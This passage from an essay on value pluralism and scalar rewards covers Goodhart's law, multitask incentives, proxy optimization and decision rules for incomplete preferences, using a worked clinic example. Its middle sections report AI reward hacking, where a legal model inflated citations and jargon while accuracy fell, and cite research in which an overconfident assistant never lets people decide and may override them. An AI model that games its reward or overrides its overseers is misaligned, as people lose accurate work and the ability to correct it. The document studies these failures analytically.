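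Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss some undominated options and that one number cannot represent every strict order of priority. They also argued that a program that receives only a total reward has no basis for adapting when its priorities change, whereas one that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn about other possible priorities while it works and switch almost immediately. They doubted that one signal could combine an animal's pain, which calls for an immediate response, with its hunger, which can wait for hours or days.

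The argument about animals is the weakest of these. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed function can combine several drives, and that the description of the situation can include their changing weights. If it includes how hungry the animal is, the reward for food can rise with hunger.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews two of the main later results on what a scalar reward can express. In 2021 Abel and colleagues proved that in every finite environment of the standard kind, strategies can be divided into good and bad in some way that no reward can produce if it depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions whichever way it turns, and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, but left-right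 and right-left are not. Together, the two acceptable routes contain the same four turns as the two unacceptable ones, so each pair has the same total reward, and the designer cannot give both acceptable routes more than both unacceptable ones. The example has more to do with memory than with the number of values, because one number is enough if the robot remembers its first turn and the designer rewards the second for matching it.

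In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues gave the exact conditions under which a scalar reward can represent preferences between strategies. The preferences must satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Putting the same event before two possible futures must also multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that does not depend on the futures.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. A director who wants as much health as possible, provided that average fairness is at least 40, violates it. This director prefers C to A because A is not fair enough. But a coin toss between A and B averages 50 for health and 50 for fairness, while one between C and B averages 32.5 for health and 62.5 for fairness. Both tosses are fair enough, so the director prefers the one with A, which offers more health.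 No scalar reward that a program maximizes on average can represent this goal.

Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 10 and 9 and a disaster is worth minus a million. Someone who maximizes the average would accept a risk of disaster just under one in a million to get the 10 instead of the 9. A bigger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers can represent such preferences. A program using them first compares the chance of avoiding disaster and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Real options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a program that followed this rule strictly would seldom use ordinary reward.

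Completeness rules out preferential gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to scalar rewards for this reason and cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and says that expressing every goal as a reward excludes incommensurability as well as incomparability. This claim is too strong if "incommensurable" means only that two values lack a common unit, because a pluralist can rank every option without one.

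### Machines that need to recognize a gap

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum always finds a preference or a tie. Listing the undominated options does not identify hard choices either, because easy choices can also have several. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be undominated, because only the second provides cake, but the choice between them is easy.

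Wang thinks combining values into a single number causes three problems for people who want AI agents to act on human values. If ethicists agree that no exact set of weights is correct, an agent with exact weights does not reflect their view. People may also distrust an agent that never treats a choice as hard. And an agent that learns from people's choices can misinterpret those choices. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about what they wanted.

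Wang suggests giving an agent several weighted sums and treating any conflict between their rankings as a gap. With health weights from 0.45 to 0.55, the sums give conflicting rankings of B against each of A-plus, A and A-minus, but all rank A-plus above A. They all rank A above B only when A's health score exceeds about 93. This reproduces the second director's gaps but does not help with C, which every sum ranks below the better of A and B. Wang also thinks that, unlike Sartre's student, an agent that recognized a gap still could not reconsider its own aims.

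The data that people provide can also hide the fact that they can't compare some options. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the model, because they may choose differently the next time. This could affect safety, since a model that is overconfident about what people want, and treats them as irrational, has less reason to defer to them.

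*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people give four answers when comparing two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Other methods often discard the comparisons that people cannot make, which also discards the evidence that two objectives conflict. In the paper's model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the options' advantages differ more across objectives. With the clinic's scores, the model's sensitivity to conflict at 0.5 and its other settings near zero, "incomparable" is the most likely answer both for A and B and for A-plus and B. The model still predicts a clear preference for a plan at (80, 20) over one at (1, 21).

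The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements gives a convex learning problem, so a program may stop at an explanation of the data that is not the best one. Their method also needs people to know when they have a gap, and Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell a gap from indifference or uncertainty.

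### When one number is enough

A single number loses nothing that matters to a choice if the chooser can rank every pair of options and the utility function gives the same ranking. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the practical requirement for reducing several rewards to one, which is knowing how a particular person would combine them.

The chooser should keep the separate scores along with the total if priorities might change or if someone may need to make up for what was lost. But a haulage firm comparing two routes by fuel and toll costs can add the costs and discard the breakdown if prices are fixed, because a dollar saved on fuel will pay for a dollar of tolls.

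## What goes wrong when the encoded function is mistaken

A correct utility function can discard information and still pick the right plan. But a limited decision-maker will often write down a function that omits a value or measures it badly. People and machines that pursue this function move effort towards whatever it scores and away from everything else, and the loss usually grows as they pursue it harder.

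*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995; first published in 1975) collects examples from working life. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also gave slightly bigger raises for better work, but cancelled the whole raise of anyone absent or late three times in six months. Many employees cared little about the extra one percent for outstanding work, but most made sure to turn up.

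In another of Kerr's examples, courts in Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. These figures don't show how much the fees mattered, because people may have started proceedings mainly in clear cases.

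Kerr thought managers make this mistake partly because they like simple numbers and reward what they can easily see. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching, but publications are easier to count. Kerr also suspected that some organizations are hypocritical and secretly want the behaviour they reward. In that case, their function is correct and only their official account of it is wrong.

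### Tasks that compete for effort

Economists had usually modelled incentives for a worker with a single task. Paying such a worker for results produces more work, and the main drawback is that the worker's income then depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

One of their examples is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they assume nobody can measure. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* for each point on the test. If the teacher should do some of both, the best bonus is:

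a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C12 measures how much the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C11 and C22 measure the same effect within each task. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the test scores.

The denominator contains the familiar reason for weak incentives, which is risk. The numerator adds another, which is that the tasks may compete for the teacher's time. If they do, C12 is positive and the bonus should be smaller. When effort on higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as effort on basic skills, and C12 is half of C22, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If the tasks make each other easier, C12 is negative and the bonus should be larger.

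A homeowner who hires a builder can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. If the builder can move attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed leads the builder to neglect care entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed price is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. They assume that work done without any care is worthless. They also assume that the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks, since a builder who would otherwise do nothing needs an incentive.

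Some evidence from fast-food restaurants fits the model. Franchise owners paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the risk that a large sales bonus would lead managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for the measurable tasks cannot draw effort away from the others.

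### The clinic's bonus

Suppose each of the clinic's scores is ten times the square root of the weekly hours staff spend on it, so each extra hour adds less. The director's true weights are 0.6 on health and 0.4 on fairness. Without a bonus, the staff willingly work 52 hours a week on improvements and divide them as the director asks. The best division is 36 hours on health and 16 on fairness, which gives scores of (60, 40) and a weighted total of 52.

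The clinic's board can measure only health, and offers a bonus for it. The staff now work 64 hours a week, 12 more than before, and spend them all on health. The scores are (80, 0) and the true total is 48, which is worse than without the bonus. The bonus would have to raise the staff's work above 75 hours a week to improve the true total.

The staff might care about fairness for its own sake and only partly follow the bonus. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI systems and assume that these systems likewise follow a mixture of the reward and the designer's real aims. The table shows the results of their formula for the clinic, with the total fixed at 52 hours and a bonus that gives health a weight of 1.

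| Influence of the bonus | Hours on health, fairness | Scores | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0, 16.0 | 60, 40 | 52.0 |
| 25% | 43.9, 8.1 | 66, 28 | 51.1 |
| 50% | 48.9, 3.1 | 70, 17 | 49.0 |
| 75% | 51.4, 0.6 | 72, 8 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 52.0, 0.0 | 72, 0 | 43.3 |

The health score never falls, so a board that sees nothing else will think the bonus is working. At 25 percent, the hours spent on fairness drop by half, but the true total falls by less than one point because small departures from the best division of hours reduce it only slightly.

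Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, effort on an unmeasured quality never exceeds its ideal level and the overall result always falls short of the best one. They describe this shortfall as inevitable, and it may be, but the theorem doesn't show that it is large. The theorem also leaves out the extra work that makes incentives attractive.

Their explanation of why designers leave things out is more persuasive. An AI system that uses several tools can misuse each one, and can also combine any two badly. If every pair can go wrong in its own way, a designer has at least 55 things to check with ten tools and at least 210 with twenty. Few designers will do almost four times as many checks when they double the number of tools.

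### The theorem on omitted values

Kerr's examples fit Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace the idea to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. They credit Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early mathematical account of how this can happen when a function omits values. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and give a machine a proxy, a function that stands in for their real aims but uses only some of those attributes. They assume that:

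- people's utility, and the proxy, rise with each attribute they cover
- resources are limited, and lowering any attribute frees some for the others
- the machine raises the proxy as far as it will go

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its proxy score.

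This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. The machine will eventually push utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy of this kind exactly when the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition.

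Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and maximizes a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement quality. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it first reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. Someone who checked the system at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have concluded that the proxy was excellent, because utility had risen with it until then.

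The result depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. The clinic's fairness score cannot go below zero, so the clinic still has 43.3 points in the table even if it neglects fairness entirely. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for resources. This rules out the possibility that staff might protect fairness in order to improve health, for example because fair treatment brought more patients in for check-ups.

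### What later work confirmed and qualified

Later experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found the predicted rise and fall in some cases. The researchers built small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and trained programs on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. As they increased the pressure to maximize the proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. They generated the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

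*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a language model for legal reasoning with an imperfect reward. The reward rose, but accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Whether a faulty measure does harm depends on the fault. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a health score that is ten points too high for every plan still ranks the plans correctly, so maximizing it is harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for ever higher scores eventually stops helping the true goal, from a strong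 form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how common very large errors are.

If a score is the sum of the goal and an error, and both follow bell curves, extreme errors are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign when the goal varies more than the error. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, about 80 percent of each extra point on a very high score reflects a real gain in the goal. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, the highest scores mostly reflect error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for the highest scores drives the goal to its minimum.

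Small errors in the encoded function can still do harm if they give a chooser something easier to pursue. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an intermediate step or go on to a valuable end, after which it must wait a long time before trying again. If the encoded function gives the step a twentieth of the reward for the end, the agent gets more reward by staying at the step forever. A clinic that scored referrals as well as recoveries could similarly end up pursuing referrals at the expense of recoveries.

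A function can also fail because it sets the wrong trade-off rate between values, even if it includes every value and measures each one accurately. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. The system has reliable figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong rate it can end up serving as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

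### Mistakes that come from forced choices

Trade-off rates can also be wrong because developers made people choose between options that they could not compare. Benavoli and colleagues model this with someone who has two utility functions and no settled weights. Each time a question forces a choice, the person draws a weight at random for the first function, gives the rest to the second, and picks the option with the higher total. The weights average t, and cluster more tightly around it the larger a number s is. For large s, the chance of choosing X over Y is approximately:

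Φ[(t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2) / (τ·|d1 − d2|)], where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here d1 and d2 are X's advantages over Y on the two functions. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns zero into 50 percent and large positive numbers into nearly 100 percent. Almost the same formula would describe someone who had a single utility function and made random errors, but with two functions the apparent errors are larger when the functions conflict.

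With t at 0.5 and s at 25, a director who had to choose would pick A over B half the time. Adding five points of health to A would raise that only to 58 percent. But the director would pick this improved plan, A-plus, over A almost every time. The director is consistent whenever one plan dominates another, but seems careless when the values conflict. A developer who fits a single function to these answers will conclude that A and B are about equally good and that the director often makes mistakes about them.

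A mistake in the function matters if a machine uses the function to decide when to consult people. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an AI assistant can carry out a new plan, keep the current one, or let the person decide. They prove that letting the person decide is never the best option for an assistant that is certain of the person's utility function and knows that the person makes random errors. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept only its best estimate of the function never let the person decide.

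If people may answer that two options are incomparable, they no longer falsely appear to make errors. Letting a person who makes no errors decide is then never dominated, whether or not the assistant is certain of that person's values. But an undominated action need not be the best one, and the assistant may be unable to rank deferring against acting. If the person does make errors, an assistant that is certain of the person's values still has reason to override their decisions.

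### Keeping one function but relying on it less

A defender of the single function can accept all these examples and reply that the designer should have been less confident in it. Suppose the clinic's designer thinks fairness is equally likely to deserve a weight of 0 or 0.4. Its average weight is then 0.2, and 52 hours of work give a true total of 49.0 instead of 43.3. Even a 50% chance that fairness matters is enough to recover most of the loss, if the designer can measure fairness.

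However, the average of several weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a designer who maximizes the average and never learns more will pursue one fixed function, with the usual risks. Uncertainty is more useful if the chooser can ask questions or guard against the worst case. If the right weight on health could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, dividing the 52 hours equally between health and fairness guarantees a total of about 51. Spending 36 hours on health and 16 on fairness gives 52 if the weight is 0.6, but 48 if it is 0.4. Karwowski and colleagues use the same principle to derive a training method that maximizes reward under the worst of the functions that might be correct.

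The designer can also update the function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular reviews can produce steady improvement if the proxy always scores the attributes where people currently gain most from extra resources. If the clinic has neglected fairness for a year, for example, its next bonus should reward fairness. The machine must also waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If it could destroy a lot of fairness for a tiny gain in health, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. A machine that left every unscored attribute alone would avoid this danger, but it would need to know what those attributes were.

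The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline in quality, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Pursuing the function less aggressively is the remedy closest to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless a proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than one that acts without any such information. If the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, though, following some proxies is better than acting without that information. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. But true reward did not fall in about four-fifths of their experiments, so stopping cautiously could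 often give up real gains. The right time to stop can also come very early. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 percent between the 15th and the 45th of 476 training steps.

These remedies make the single function much safer, and the case for several values is weaker if its supporters compare them only with a function that is never revised and is maximized without limit. But the remedies depend on information that the function doesn't contain, such as the current level of fairness or how wrong the weights might be. The director has to get this information elsewhere, and separate scores are an obvious source.

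### Lists of values can be incomplete too

Scoring values separately does not protect a value that nobody has listed. Suppose the director keeps health and fairness apart, forgets staff morale, and looks for a plan that no other plan dominates on the two listed values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first proof still applies. If a plan leaves morale above its minimum, the clinic can lower morale slightly and use the freed resources to improve health without changing fairness, which gives a plan that dominates the first. Every undominated plan therefore has morale at its minimum. Stopping at the first acceptable plan may do less damage, but a monist can do that too.

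The director could add morale and other goals to the list, but longer lists take more time and attention. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) found in simulations that firms with many goals can stop changing. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal so that their errors partly cancel. That could help with errors that differ between measures, but if every measure of health leaves out people who never reach the clinic, the average will leave them out too.

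## Choosing when some options are unranked

A director with a complete list of values may still be unable to rank plan A against plan B. The director can choose by applying a rule to the incomplete ranking, although critics of pluralism conclude that the director cannot choose rationally, because rational choice means taking the best option and neither plan is best. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed several such rules, which differ in how they treat compromises like plan C and in whether they give the clinic's present plan an advantage.

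### A set of weightings

Suppose the director thinks health deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to fairness, and has no reason to narrow the range. The director prefers one plan to another if its weighted total is higher at every weight in the range. If each plan has the higher total at some weights, the director leaves the two unranked.

| Plan | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
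|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus (85, 20) | 39.5 | 52.5 | 65.5 |
| A (80, 20) | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| A-minus (75, 20) | 36.5 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| B (20, 80) | 62 | 50 | 38 |
| C (45, 45) | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Every weight puts A-plus above A and A above A-minus. The director can't rank B against C, or either of them against any version of A. The director can still make many trade-offs. A plan at (80, 55) beats B at every weight, because 60 extra points of health outweigh 25 lost points of fairness even when health has its lowest weight. Each total changes at a steady rate as the weight changes, so the director only has to check the weights 0.3 and 0.7.

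In 1962 Aumann proved that people with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that gives the higher number to whichever of two options they prefer. But such a function also gives numbers to the options they cannot rank, so it does not show where the gaps are. A set of functions does. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the theorem, which Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved in 1998 and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. It covers preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Apart from the trivial requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself, the preferences must satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. They do so exactly when there is a set of utility functions such that:

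X ≽ Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an average utility as Y.

One utility function is enough only when preferences are complete, meaning that the person can compare every pair of options. Otherwise, a set of functions is needed. These functions need not be weightings of separate values, so even a person with only one value might need a set.

### Maximality

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no available option is better. The rule of maximality permits any maximal option. It needs only the director's preferences between pairs of plans, not numbers. None of the five plans is optimal, but A-plus, B and C are maximal, so the rule permits those three and rules out A and A-minus. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the rule back at least to Aumann's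 1962 article and names the statistician Peter Walley as its main advocate.

Maximality always permits at least one plan if the list of plans is finite and the director's preferences contain no circles. Suppose the director starts with any plan and, as long as they prefer another plan to the current one, switches to it. Without circles, they never return to a plan they have left, so on a finite list they must eventually reach a plan to which they prefer no other. Maximality permits that plan.

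If either condition fails, there may be no maximal option. In the earlier example of three apartments compared by majority vote on location, rent and size, each apartment loses to another, so none is maximal. And if the clinic could reach any health score below 80 but not 80 itself, every plan would have a better alternative.

In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Sen points out that eating from either stack is better than starving. The ass cannot identify a best option, but both haystacks are maximal, meaning that it ranks no option above them. One stack was very likely bigger, so the gap in the ass's ranking was "tentative", meaning that more information or thought could have closed it. A gap is "assertive" if it remains after the chooser has reasoned as far as possible. The ass had to act whether the gap was tentative or assertive,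 a condition that Sen (1997) had earlier called "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

This answers the objection that gaps make choice impossible, but it does not show that a chooser with gaps will ever change anything. Maximality rules out doing nothing only when another option is better. If the clinic could carry on with last year's plan, at (50, 40), the director could not rank that plan against A, B or C, so maximality would permit it too.

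### Levi's rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in the 1970s, called E-admissibility. It permits an option only if at least one weighting in the set gives no other option a higher total. Levi was mainly concerned with people who are unsure of probabilities, but *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) states the rule for combinations of probabilities and utility functions, so it also covers the director's weights.

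Of A, B and C, Levi's rule permits only A and B, because no weight gives C the highest total. Maximality also permits C, because C beats A when the weight is 0.3 and beats B when it is 0.7. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, maximality allows a different probability to be used when comparing an option with each rival, while Levi's rule requires one probability that works against all of them.

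Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a similar example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. A safe bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, a tails bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a mixed bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The safe bet is maximal, but it is not the best at any probability of heads. Taking the tails bet with a probability of 20 percent and the mixed bet with a probability of 80 percent would pay 2.4 on average whichever way the coin landed, so Troffaes suggests that the safe bet should perhaps not count as optimal. The same argument applies to C, because an even lottery between A and B averages 50 on both values.

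Levi's rule and maximality agree whenever there are only two options. They also agree if the chooser can take any lottery over the options, since C then loses to a lottery under both rules. The dispute is about choosers who have three or more options and cannot or will not choose by lottery.

Levi's rule permits C when the only alternative is A or B, but not when both are available. A director therefore cannot apply the rule by comparing two plans at a time, a limitation that *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) describes as typical of it. The rule is also harder to compute in general, according to *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022). A chooser with little time can find the maximal options first and test only those, since every option that passes Levi's test is also maximal.

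The rule also depends on weights that make no difference to the director's preferences between plans. Suppose two factions run the clinic, one giving health a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7, and nobody uses a weight in between. The preferences they share are exactly the director's. A new compromise plan at (55, 55) would beat both A and B at a weight of 0.5, so Levi's rule permits it for the director. But B would beat it at 0.3 and A would at 0.7, so the rule forbids it for the factions. Levi argued for the rule only for sets of weights without such gaps. That restriction is reasonable for an undecided person, but a pluralist might doubt that every weight between two defensible ones is also defensible.

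A cautious director might still want C, because its worst-case total in the range is 45, compared with 38 for both A and B. A rule of choosing the plan with the highest worst-case total would select C, as it selects the safe bet in the coin example. But that rule gives each plan a single number, so a director who always followed it would have a complete ranking. Maximality lets the director choose C out of caution without having to be cautious every time.

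### Keeping the present plan

The veto rule takes into account what the chooser has now, which maximality and Levi's rule do not. Under this rule, the chooser leaves the present position only for an option that is no worse on any value. The rule needs no weights, because it only requires comparing the new option with the present position on each value separately.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a related rule, called inertia, in 1986. Under this rule, people who are unsure of the probabilities keep their current plan unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider possible. Applied to weights instead of probabilities, the rule is less rigid than the veto rule. It would let the director switch from A to a plan at (70, 50), because that plan's totals at the two ends of the range are 56 and 64, compared with 38 and 62 for A. The veto rule forbids this switch because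 health falls by ten points. The two rules would agree if the director's range ran from 0 to 1.

The veto rule's main advantage is that it prevents the losing swap from A to B to A-minus, which maximality permits one step at a time. But under the veto rule, the result depends on where the clinic started. With the same five plans and the same values, a director who began with A-minus could end up with A-plus, while directors who began with B or C would stay where they were. The rule gives no guidance to a new clinic with no plan. It may also be unclear when a plan becomes the present one, for example if the director has announced B but hired nobody to carry it out.

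### What settles the choice

If the director has narrowed the list to only A-plus and B, he or she needs something other than the ranking to decide between them. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose for a reason, but they pick when they are indifferent between the options and would rather have any of them than none, as when taking one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf.

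Choosing between A-plus and B differs from choosing between the tins of soup because the director is not indifferent. A few cents off one tin would be enough to decide which to buy, but the extra five points of health in A-plus do not decide between it and B. The director could still toss a coin, though the patients, unlike anyone buying soup, would have good reason to care how it landed.

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, thought that choosing without a decisive reason was normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his contrast between two views of human agency. On the "rationalist" view, reasons require a particular action. On the "classical" view, which Raz preferred, reasons make some options eligible and the will chooses among them. Someone who feels like having a banana may take it rather than a pear, but only once other reasons have failed to settle the choice.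 People who have to give up one of two incommensurable goods may not want to give up either, and they simply choose one.

Chang also thinks that reasons can fail to settle a choice, but holds that people can then create new ones by committing themselves. A director who commits the clinic to fairness would gain a new reason to choose B, and the commitment could guide later decisions too. This explains better than Raz's account why people come to care about the option they chose. The director could equally well have committed the clinic to health, so the new reason cannot show that the commitment to fairness was correct, but this matters less if both commitments were permissible.

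Other pluralists think that good judgment can settle the matter. Thomas Nagel argued that someone who has taken justification as far as it will go may proceed "without further justification, but without irrationality either". He thought practical wisdom shows itself in particular decisions over time rather than in general principles. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people can choose between goods without ranking them, by giving each good its due. Parents do not love their children as an "aggregate child collective" in which they could trade one child for another. One could read this as a case for C in the clinic example, since a score of 20 for fairness or health may be less than patients are due. But a director who thinks so has a minimum in mind for each value, so weighted sums were the wrong way to describe the director's preferences.

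The encyclopedia raises an objection to Raz that also applies to picking. Choosing without reasons seems arbitrary, which is fine for fruit but doubtful for moral choices, which people expect to be able to defend. Sen accepts that reasons can run out even in a serious case. In his example, Ashraf can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Sen thinks Ashraf could reasonably do either. Many readers will think that a thousand lives clearly matter more, in which case the options are ranked and the example doesn't support Sen's point.

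The objection is strongest when the gap is tentative. A director who could learn more about how patients would fare under each plan should usually do so before tossing a coin. When the gap is assertive, though, a utility function doesn't help. A director with no reason to prefer a weight of 0.6 to one of 0.4 can choose 0.6 and calculate that A is better than B, but the choice of weight is arbitrary.

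The director can also defend choosing B by saying that no available plan was better, which is itself a comparison. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that even people who think comparisons justify choices can accept that a choice between incomparable options may be justified. This defence will not satisfy a patient who asks why the clinic chose B instead of A-plus. Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and several other pluralists accepted that some conflicts have no rational resolution and thought it a mistake to expect one.

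### Lotteries over unranked plans

An even lottery between A and B has an average total of 50 at every weight, and C has 45, so the lottery is better than C under all of the director's weightings. But the director does not prefer A to C, or B to C. It seems odd to prefer the lottery to C without preferring either of its possible outcomes to C.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, defines a principle called Negative Dominance. It holds that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the preferred lottery to some possible outcome of the other. Every plausible theory satisfies this principle when preferences are complete, but when some options are unranked, the principle conflicts with independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option never changes how they rank.

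Lederman's proof does not assume a set of weightings. It does assume that when only one value is uncertain, the director treats a lottery as exactly as good as its average. With the clinic's scores, the argument runs as follows:

1. An even lottery between (5, 45) and (85, 45) is as good as C, because fairness is 45 in both and health averages 45. An even lottery between (45, 5) and (45, 85) is as good as C for the same reason.
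2. By independence, mixing these two lotteries equally is also as good as C. This gives an even chance of each of the four plans.
3. Replace (5, 45) with (5, 85), and (45, 5) with (85, 5). Each change improves one value and leaves the other alone, so the lottery is now better than C.
4. The plans (5, 85) and (45, 85) have the same fairness, so an even lottery between them is as good as (25, 85). Likewise, one between (85, 5) and (85, 45) is as good as (85, 25).
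5. By independence again, an even lottery between (25, 85) and (85, 25) is better than C.

With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the director cannot rank C against either of the two plans in the last step, because each plan totals 67 at one end of the range and 43 at the other, while C always totals 45. The director therefore prefers the lottery to C but prefers neither of its outcomes to C, which violates Negative Dominance.

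Someone who accepts all the other assumptions has to give up Negative Dominance, independence or the gaps. The standard theory of sets of utility functions includes independence, so its supporters usually give up Negative Dominance. This is easier to accept if the choice will come up often, because over many years drawing lots would work out much like alternating between A and B, which is better than C on both values. In a single year, however, the clinic will have either A or B, and neither option matches the average of (50, 50).

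Lederman explores giving up independence instead, because averaging discards information about which scores occur together. An even lottery between (80, 80) and (20, 20) also averages (50, 50), but its good outcome is clearly better than C. In this alternative theory, a lottery is worth its average if all its outcomes can be ranked against one another. The lottery between (80, 80) and (20, 20) is then better than C, while the director has a gap between C and the lottery over A and B. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent with Negative Dominance, but has not found a simple formula for the preferences it allows. People usually reject independence because they want to avoid bad outcomes, and Lederman does not see how that could explain these cases.

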